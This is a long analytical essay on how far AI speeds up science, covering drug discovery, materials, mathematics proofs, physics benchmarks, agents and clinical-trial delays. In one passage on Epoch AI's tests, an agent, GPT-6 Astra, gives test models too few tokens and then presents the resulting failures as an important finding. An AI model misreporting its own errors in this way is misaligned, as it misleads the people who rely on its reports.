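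Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, has gone much further. Around 2019, the company used AI to look for a protein that drives the scarring and chose one called TNIK. A generative model then proposed molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. Insilico had a candidate drug after about 18 months. Reaching that stage often takes several years.

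*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is hopeful because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. However, only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo, so the averages are very uncertain. The trial mainly tested safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

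A larger Phase 3 trial, which regulators usually require before approval, has now begun. Insilico Medicine (September 2026) announced in "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3..." that the first patient received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Rentosertib would then reach the market in 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the work began, which is about average for a new drug. AI seems to have saved time in the early stages, but they were a small part of the whole process.

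In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) reviewed trials of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, a much better rate than usual. Of the ten that had completed Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, four had succeeded, about the usual rate. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties and no better than people at choosing which protein to target.

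The failures fit this too. In 2023, BenevolentAI's skin treatment for eczema proved safe in a trial but didn't relieve symptoms. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after early signs of benefit faded in longer follow-up.

Insilico calls its Phase 3 trial the first for a drug designed with generative AI. If that is right, no such drug has yet been approved by the usual route, which includes a Phase 3 trial. Under a looser definition of AI, some approved drugs could count, because chemists have used software to help design drugs for decades and companies have an incentive to call almost any such software AI.

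### Materials

DeepMind's GNoME, a system for finding new crystals, has the largest gap between prediction and use. It learned from about 48,000 stable materials, already known from experiments and conventional calculations, to approximate the laws of quantum chemistry, which are well understood but very slow to compute directly. It then scanned millions of possible compounds and predicted 2.2 million new crystals, classing 380,000 of them as stable enough to be worth trying to make.

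Kohli estimates that this was equivalent to 800 years of scientific progress. The list of "stable" crystals includes 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and more than 500 materials that might conduct lithium ions in batteries, 25 times as many as scientists had previously reported. But "stable" here means that a simulation predicts the crystal won't break down into other compounds at low temperature. Kohli acknowledges that chemists still have to make the crystals and find out whether they are useful.

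When DeepMind published its list of 380,000 predicted crystals in 2023, it reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. That is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but it covers only about 0.2% of the list.

Some chemists think even the claim of 380,000 new materials is misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They prefer to call the entries compounds and reserve "material" for something with a demonstrated use.

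Making the crystals automatically has also proved difficult. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues reexamined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the compounds made was new. They found that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns, and that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

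GNoME's 380,000 predicted crystals were less immediately useful than AlphaFold's protein structures, although the number of predictions makes the two achievements look comparable. Biologists already wanted the structures of particular proteins and could use a prediction the same day. Hardly anyone was waiting for a particular GNoME crystal, and an engineer who wants a better battery still needs to know which crystal to make, how to make it and whether it will last.

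### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Even useful tools could harm science if they drew everyone to the same questions. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the most prominent evidence that this is happening.

Researchers analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it came to lead research projects 1.37 years sooner.

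Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew repeated samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests more people were working on the same subject without building on each other's results.

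When Lubroth asked Kohli about these findings, Kohli called them "a classic correlation versus causation phenomenon". Fields with plenty of data and scientists who are used to computers take up AI first, so AI papers will cluster there whether or not AI changes what anyone chooses to study. He said the other fields will catch up as they collect more data.

The study itself gives Kohli some support. Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data seemed to explain the clustering better than a topic's popularity or funding did, though they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers that much less than it used to. AI was used in fewer than 1% of the papers, so the rest of science could carry on much as before.

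Kohli's objection applies at least as much to the favourable findings. Ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely both to try AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but this can't rule out every difference between them. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records and found a 2.5% advantage for AlphaFold users, which is a far more believable effect for one tool than a tripling.

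Many of the AI methods in the *Nature* study are also quite old. The most common include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques that scientists used long before AlphaFold. Results for these methods may not apply to newer systems, and they don't seem to apply to AlphaFold. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 laboratory structures and found that the share of work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied, mostly because of papers that cited AlphaFold and proteins for which its confidence scores were high.

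Sun and colleagues offer a simple explanation of why AI might narrow one field and broaden another. Let z be a project's distance from what scientists already know, and let

r(z) = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it.

Let r be the factor by which AI multiplies a project's chance of success, and z how unfamiliar the project is. If r is largest for familiar projects, AI will draw even more scientists to them. If r grows with z, AI will draw scientists towards unfamiliar projects. Suppose AI raises the chance of solving a familiar protein's structure from 80% to 88%, so r is 1.1, and the chance of solving an unfamiliar one from 20% to 40%, so r is 2. The unfamiliar protein is still the riskier choice, but by less than before, so more laboratories will try it.

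A funder of antibiotic research could ask the same question about a proposed model. A model that only recognises close relatives of penicillin would mostly speed up work chemists can already do, and bacteria may already resist many of the molecules it finds. A model that works on unfamiliar kinds of molecules would be worth more, even if it were wrong more often.

### How often a prediction became a benefit

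Of these systems, only the weather models have gone from good predictions to something the public uses every day, which took about two years. They had unusual advantages. Agencies already collected the data and issued forecasts, anyone could check a prediction within days, and a learned model could run beside the old one until forecasters trusted it.

AlphaFold took five years from the start of the project to the public database, and within another three it had measurably changed what biologists studied. A benefit to patients will take longer. Hill and Stein describe how biologists first reported the structure of a key HIV protein in 1989, and regulators approved saquinavir, the first drug to block it, in 1995. That was exceptionally quick, because the AIDS epidemic led regulators to speed up their reviews. The usual time is 10 to 15 years. Counting from the database's release in July 2021,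 a drug that began with an AlphaFold structure would therefore arrive in 2027 at the earliest, and more probably between 2031 and 2036. It is too soon to judge AlphaFold's medical value.

The economist Daron Acemoglu left scientific breakthroughs out of his ten-year forecast of AI's effect on the economy because he thought large-scale breakthroughs were unlikely in that time. Agrawal and colleagues disagree, arguing that AI is already changing how science produces knowledge. The record so far is compatible with both views, since knowledge about proteins has grown faster than noticeable benefits to patients.

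These are also the famous cases. Kohli's unit chooses problems for their promise, but few of its projects are as well known as AlphaFold. Ordinary projects, with less money and less suitable problems, will presumably produce benefits less often.

Rentosertib is a much better guide to the antibiotic search than AlphaFold or the weather models. It suggests that the board should keep its lead time at about ten years, even if AI designs the molecule quickly, and should expect most candidates to fail. If the board assumed AI would halve the lead time, it would count five years of benefit that patients are unlikely to get.

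## Whether general models make specialised ones obsolete

Even if the antibiotic search takes ten years, the model the foundation pays for may be out of date much sooner. If a general-purpose model can pick out promising molecules equally well in 2029, the foundation's model will add nothing from then on, even if AGI is still decades away.

General models have overtaken specialised ones in parts of mathematics, but not in protein structure prediction or weather forecasting.

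### Mathematics

In July 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and finished one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One solution took three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

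A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Aristotle, a specialised system Harmonic built to prove theorems in Lean, also reached gold-medal level, so not all specialised systems had fallen behind. But AlphaProof's lead over general models had lasted only about a year. According to the timeline on Lean's website, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the silver medal in November 2025, after general models had already beaten that score.

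Progress in 2026 was much faster. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September and released hundreds of further results in October. Williams also reports that the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was solved in November.

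Few people expected this. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters in July still expected one in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they expected one around 2035. A university using those forecasts would have badly misjudged how long a specialised theorem prover would stay useful.

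### How two of the proofs came about

Erdős's question was how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better grid, with a carefully chosen spacing, that gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The OpenAI model showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. However small δ is, these arrangements eventually beat Erdős's grid.

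Mathematicians can describe the old grid with numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems, whose extra symmetries create more pairs of points at the right distance. Number theorists knew the tools well but hadn't expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane.

OpenAI (2026) states that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, aimed it at this problem or given it a special system for searching through proof strategies. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős's problems to test it on, and the model produced the proof itself. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining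 it. The model had not given a value for δ, but one of these mathematicians, Will Sawin, showed that it can be 0.014.

People contributed far more to the Riemann proof. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how closely the number of primes follows a smooth estimate. Alpöge worked on it with Claude. According to his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and he found the right setting in which to try the same thing on the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him.

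His main example involves a method that had already worked on an easier version of the hypothesis. The method relies on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a long chain of mathematical transformations. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links to study primes up to X, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

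Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that Alpöge's result with Claude, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. In an earlier article for the magazine, Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the summary by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Claude is a general system, but a specialist was using it, and someone who knew no number theory would probably not have got the same proof from it in 2026.

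### The specialised tools that survived

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, because versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. An expert who read his short summary told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

Mathematicians checked the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that a formal statement of the hypothesis already existed in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and that experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not an easier one, and several independent programs then checked the proof.

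General models have therefore made AlphaProof much less important. But Lean, which is very narrow software, has become more valuable as general models have improved, because they can now produce proofs far faster than anyone can read them. So has Mathlib, which mathematicians wrote by hand over many years.

The pace at which general models improve can help a specialised research team decide where to put its effort. In August, a group of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic reported that the agents used software built for such tasks and that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's newest models took 30 hours, about a ninth as long. A company that had spent the autumn making a specialised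 prover twice as fast would still have fallen behind. If it had added to Mathlib instead, the new models could have used its work.

### Calculations in physics

General models are also good at theoretical physics, at least once somebody has turned a question into a calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in different branches of the field. Each problem had an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. It tested five ordinary commercial agents on them, once with web search and once without.

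| Model behind the agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Average cost per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 (at list price) |

Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong until the experts rechecked them and found the errors in their own solutions. The weaker agents made mistakes that a specialist would have noticed. Gemini and GLM, for example, took formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime from an earlier paper and used them on a four-dimensional problem. Removing web search made little difference to most scores, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

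The agents could also write and run their own programs. In one problem, they had to find the size of the patterns that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate. The expected method is to divide the space above the plate into a grid, solve the equations of fluid flow on it numerically, and measure the patterns that appear. Because physicists already know these equations, the language model can write a program to calculate the flow instead of predicting it directly.

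By October, agents had not led a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents propose problems that physicists find dull. When a problem proves too hard, agents also rarely find a simpler one that is just as interesting, as a good researcher would. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions, and they may not last. In November, Anthropic announced that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

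### Proteins and the weather

A language model can't replace AlphaFold by writing a program that simulates a protein's atoms, because the simulation would take too much computing power. AlphaFold learned from database files that give the coordinates of the thousands of atoms in each protein structure. Scientific papers discuss these structures in words and pictures, so a model could learn everything in the papers and still be poor at predicting where the atoms of a new protein go.

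The problem is even clearer in weather forecasting. GraphCast describes the atmosphere at one moment with about 235 million numbers, such as the temperature and wind at many heights above each point on a grid. A language model that wrote out the next state as text would need at least one token (the unit in which these models read and write) for each number. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so one six-hour step would cost about $9,400 and a ten-day forecast nearly $380,000. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute on one chip. The main difficulty, though, is that nothing in a language model's training on text would make the numbers right.

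A developer could train one very large model on text, protein structures and weather records together. That might work well, and it would make the distinction between general and specialised models less clear. But the model would need the same structures and records as specialised models, so the years people spent collecting them would not be wasted. It is also unclear whether learning from novels and computer code would make a model better at predicting rain.

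So far, the models that have overtaken AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast are mostly other specialised ones. DeepMind followed GraphCast with GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts instead of one. AlphaFold 3 handles many kinds of molecule, yet it predicted how drug molecules bind to proteins better than software designed only for that task. This fits the bitter lesson fairly well, since a broader model that learned from data beat narrower tools, but it doesn't suggest that a chatbot will outperform AlphaFold 3.

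This case for specialised models rests mainly on how the two kinds of model work. A direct comparison would be better evidence, and it could still overturn the argument. In that comparison, a general model without access to AlphaFold would have to predict structures that laboratories had not yet published.

### Agents that use specialised models

For most scientists, the choice between general and specialised models is becoming less important, because an agent can use both. In an antibiotic search, an agent might read the literature and choose a bacterial protein that a drug could block. It would send the protein's sequence to AlphaFold, which would return a predicted shape and a confidence score for each part. If the scores were high where a drug would bind, the agent could pass the shape to a second model that ranks molecules by how well they fit. It would then look up which of the best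 candidates are for sale and draft a plan for testing them.

In this arrangement, a better general model makes AlphaFold more useful, much as better proof-writing models made Lean more useful. A small laboratory without a computational biologist can now run the whole sequence. But the agent may misuse the tools, for example by treating a confident prediction as a fact.

Agents might go further and build specialised models themselves. Given enough measurements of which molecules kill which bacteria, an agent can already write the code to train a network on them. If agents get good at this, a specialised model that takes a team two years to build in 2026 might take an agent an afternoon in 2029. Specialised models would be as useful as ever, but funders would have little reason to pay people to build them early.

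Inventing a better kind of model is harder than applying a known recipe. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. That technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that an agent in 2026 would have been unlikely to invent AlphaFold's design by itself.

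Biologists also face a practical obstacle. Anthropic sells its newest model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in biology. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to the other form, Mythos. An antibiotic team would probably qualify, but it would need Anthropic's permission, whereas anybody can use AlphaFold's database.

The large companies seem to be moving towards general systems, judging by John Jumper's switch to AI coding and the break-up of OpenAI's science group. However, Google's new research agent can still consult AlphaFold's database, so the company evidently expects scientists to need it. Neglect may be a greater risk to specialised models than obsolescence. If the people who could build the next AlphaFold all work on general models, nobody will build it, whether or not a general model could do its job. A charity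 or government might then get more for its money by funding specialised models than it used to, because fewer rich laboratories would be doing the same work.

### Whether AI scientists can work alone

A general model would only have to predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold does to make it obsolete, but it would have to do much more to replace the people who choose problems and judge results.

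*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's agents can't make discoveries on their own in the natural sciences, and that making them larger won't be enough. Bisht and colleagues accept that agents are already useful assistants. They also exempt mathematics, where a proof checker can point out an error within seconds. In materials science, by contrast, calculating whether a compound is stable may take hours and give only a rough answer, and trying to make the compound can take months.

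One example is the search for better solid materials to carry charge inside a battery. An agent can look for materials that conduct lithium ions well, but a battery also has to be cheap to manufacture and stable where the materials meet. Somebody has to decide which of these problems is holding the field back, and usually a person has made that choice before the agent starts. Bisht and colleagues worry that people who rely on AI will tend to choose whatever is easiest to measure.

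The agents' training data also leave out much of what chemists know. Journals seldom publish failed experiments, and chemists rarely write down which published recipes need adjusting. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained partly on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. The result is good reason to think the missing knowledge matters. It also shows how a laboratory can supply that knowledge, by keeping its failed results and training a model on them.

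Their third concern is that developers train models to give answers people like, which pushes the models towards familiar ideas. They asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose hypotheses and found that the answers converged. In a battery search, many agents could all recommend the same few families of materials. This gives funders a reason not to rely on even the best general model alone for ideas.

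They are less convincing when they argue that a model trained on published work is unlikely to contradict it. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out, and later won a Nobel Prize for it. They write that a statistical model would probably have dismissed his result, but many of his colleagues also dismissed it for years. And in May 2026 a language model disproved a conjecture that most experts had believed for almost 80 years. This was possible because mathematicians could check the proof, which suggests that slow and ambiguous feedback may be a bigger obstacle in the natural sciences than a preference for consensus.

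This is also the main uncertainty about how far the success in mathematics will spread. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, says he thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend very far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Antibiotics fall somewhere in between, because a laboratory can definitely test whether a molecule kills a bacterium but can't run a million of those tests an hour.

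Epoch AI's tests on its own office work give some idea of how well agents do when nobody has reduced a task to a calculation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers judged models by the standards they apply to employees. In October, the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. They were better at defined tasks such as data analysis than at ones that needed judgment. They could suggest promising lines of research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

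A scientist would worry about that mistake more than about an ordinary wrong answer, because someone who read only the conclusions might never notice it. An agent searching for antibiotics could similarly report that a molecule doesn't work when the real problem was a badly prepared sample.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports the next round, which covered six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a job without supervision.

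Epoch AI has already partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI does desk research, so its results are not direct evidence about laboratories. But they suggest that a foundation should still pay a scientist to supervise its agents in 2027, and check every few months whether that is still necessary.

Bisht and colleagues cite a study of scientific agents in which the underlying language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it, such as its memory and its division into several agents, for only 1.5%. A laboratory that spends two years building its own agent software on top of a 2026 model is therefore taking a considerable risk, because the next model will probably improve results more than the software did and may make the software unnecessary.

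### What remains when a model is replaced

A model's results can stay useful after the model is replaced. The neural network that picked out halicin in 2019 is presumably long out of date, but halicin still kills resistant bacteria. If rentosertib works, patients will benefit just as much even if a newer model could have designed it in a day.

How much a funder loses when a general model overtakes its specialised one depends on whether the project needs the model once or continually. Suppose the foundation's model finds a good molecule in year 2 and a general model overtakes it in year 3. The foundation loses nothing, because the remaining eight years are laboratory work and trials that don't use the model. But if it had planned to design a new molecule with the model every year for ten years, it would get only about three years of use from it. A weather agency also needs its model continually,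 because it forecasts every day. The public doesn't lose when a better model takes over, but whoever paid for the old one can't credit it with any benefit after that.

A project is most likely to become obsolete when its only product is the model's output. If GNoME's successor produces a more reliable list of crystals, the entries on the old list that nobody tried to make will be of very little use, but the data on known crystals that GNoME was trained on will be as useful as before.

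The antibiotic board can find out fairly cheaply whether it needs a specialised model. Suppose its laboratory tests 5,000 molecules against a resistant bacterium and sets aside the results for 500 of them, including ten that killed the bacterium. A small model trained on the other 4,500 results picks the 50 molecules out of the 500 that it rates most likely to work, and a general agent does the same with the same data and its usual tools. A random choice of 50 would include one of the ten on average. The specialised model is worth having if its list includes seven of the ten and the agent's includes three, but the board can do without it if both lists include seven. The results must stay unpublished, since a general model may have memorised anything that appeared in a journal.

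The board could repeat the test with each new generation of models at very little cost. It would then learn from its own measurements when its model had become obsolete, rather than having to guess the date in advance.

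## How far experiments, data and trials would slow AGI

An antibiotic discovered by an AGI would still need laboratory tests, trials and approval. The benefit-year model counted the time these steps take as the deployment lag, which greatly affected the value of the foundation's own search. People who disagree about how long the lag would be mostly argue about cancer, because AI companies often promise to cure it.

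### A drug that takes twelve years

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AGI makes discovery ten times faster, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 8.4, so patients get the drug only about 1.4 times as fast.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a project's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

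1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Here f is a third and s is 10. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies the law to a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%.

The result changes a lot if trials get shorter too:

| Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Times as fast |
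|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 8.6 |

Halving the length of trials helps patients as much as making discovery instantaneous. AGI could bring close to a tenfold gain only if trials and approval already took about a year when it arrived.

The table follows a drug that works, but most candidates fail. Suppose a small company can afford only one candidate at a time, each has a one in ten chance of success, and failures show up four years into trials. On average, the company would go through nine failures of eight years each before a 12-year success, for a total of 84 years. Making discovery ten times faster would cut this to 48 years. If discovery stayed slow but half of all candidates succeeded, the average would be 20 years, and with both improvements it would be just under 13.

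The drug industry tests many candidates at once, so it doesn't have to wait 84 years for a success. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% would give it five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug would still spend eight years in trials. There is no sign of such a rise yet. In the review by Jayatunga and colleagues, AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 2 at about the usual rate.

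### Javorsky's argument about cancer

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that companies promising a cure from superintelligence have misidentified the problem. When her father fell ill with oesophageal cancer, about 20% of patients survived five years. Fourteen years later, the figure was 21.9%, although medical knowledge had grown enormously. She concludes that a lack of intelligence isn't holding treatment back.

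One obstacle is that cancer is more than 200 diseases, and cells within a single tumour can go wrong in different ways. Biologists' standard list of the "hallmarks" that cancers share grew from six in 2000 to at least 14 by 2022. Cancer turned out to be more complicated as scientists measured it better, so Javorsky doesn't expect a single cure.

The measurements an AI would need are also missing. Like Du, Javorsky thinks biologists have to rely on measurements because biology has no compact laws to calculate from. By her account, simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe even if graphics processors covered the Earth. AlphaFold avoids simulating every atom by learning from decades of clean laboratory data, but cancer researchers have nothing comparable. Hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing. Up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate,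 and 97% of the treatments that cure mice fail in people.

Some of the gaps are hard to fill. Transformer gives the example of a tumour that stops responding to a drug. A doctor can take a sample, but measuring a cell's contents kills the cell, so nobody can watch the same cells evolve. Researchers can watch cells grow in a dish, but a dish leaves out most of what happens in a body.

Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that most trials for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's need to follow patients for five or six years. The COVID vaccines, which people often cite to argue that trials could be much faster, took less than a year partly because someone exposed to COVID shows symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so a trial can produce an answer quickly. Scientists had also been developing and testing the mRNA technology behind the vaccines for more than a decade.

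Other barriers come from rules and incentives that people could change now. The US drug regulator, the FDA, still largely judges a drug by its average effect on everyone in the trial. If a drug gives 30% of patients an extra 20 months of life and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is six months, and the drug may fail. Javorsky wants trials that select patients by the biology of their tumours and test several drugs side by side. She would also let regulators approve promising drugs conditionally and withdraw them quickly if later trial results are disappointing.

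Her other example, which concerns our foundation directly, is halicin, an antibiotic candidate that AI identified. It still isn't available to patients, and Javorsky blames the market. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, so the company sells little of it. There may be other reasons too, but even if an AGI designed a hundred better antibiotics, they would face the same market.

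Some of what Javorsky wants doesn't require new drugs. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, notes that nearly 100% of breast cancer patients survive for five years if doctors find the cancer before it spreads, compared with about a third if they find it later. Part of that difference arises because the five years are counted from an earlier point when the diagnosis is early. Still, in the MASAI trial, breast screening with AI that was far from AGI led to 12% fewer cancers appearing between screening rounds.

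Javorsky is less convincing about money. She compares the $540 billion that she says private markets will spend on superintelligence in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion. But much of the spending on AI goes on data centres that also serve paying customers, and investors wouldn't necessarily have put the money into cancer research. Biotechnology companies are short of funding, but perhaps for reasons other than AI spending.

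### Why Amodei still expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts many of the same limits. His 2024 essay imagines millions of copies of his "powerful AI" working at 10 to 100 times human speed and directing experiments as well as analysing the results. He then borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so he asks what would run short if intelligence were plentiful. He lists five things:

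- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Predictability. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Human constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits.
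- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Because of these limits, he thinks AGI wouldn't transform the world in days. But he thinks biology could still move about ten times faster, because he estimates that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a way to measure living things or alter them precisely.

Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent limits the number of discoveries. The same few people often make more than one. Many successful projects were small and unfashionable, so large budgets can't have been essential. And some discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI teams could work on hundreds at once.

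This is how he arrives at 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup that he calls a guess. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some have to be repeated. The steps after a discovery can also be slow. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023, about 11 years after researchers showed that the technique could edit DNA.

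He answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients a trial needs generally falls with the square of the drug's effect. If a weak drug needs 1,600 patients, one four times as effective needs only about 100. Hospitals that recruit 400 patients a year would take four years to fill the first trial and three months to fill the second.

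Amodei points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a drug that works really well to take about a year from start to finish.

Amodei forecasts that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He supports this by noting that the death rate has been falling by about 2% a year, but at that pace it would drop by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% drop would take almost 150 years. Part of the past decline also came from people smoking less, which better biology can't speed up. For his forecast to come true, AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress.

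### Where the two disagree

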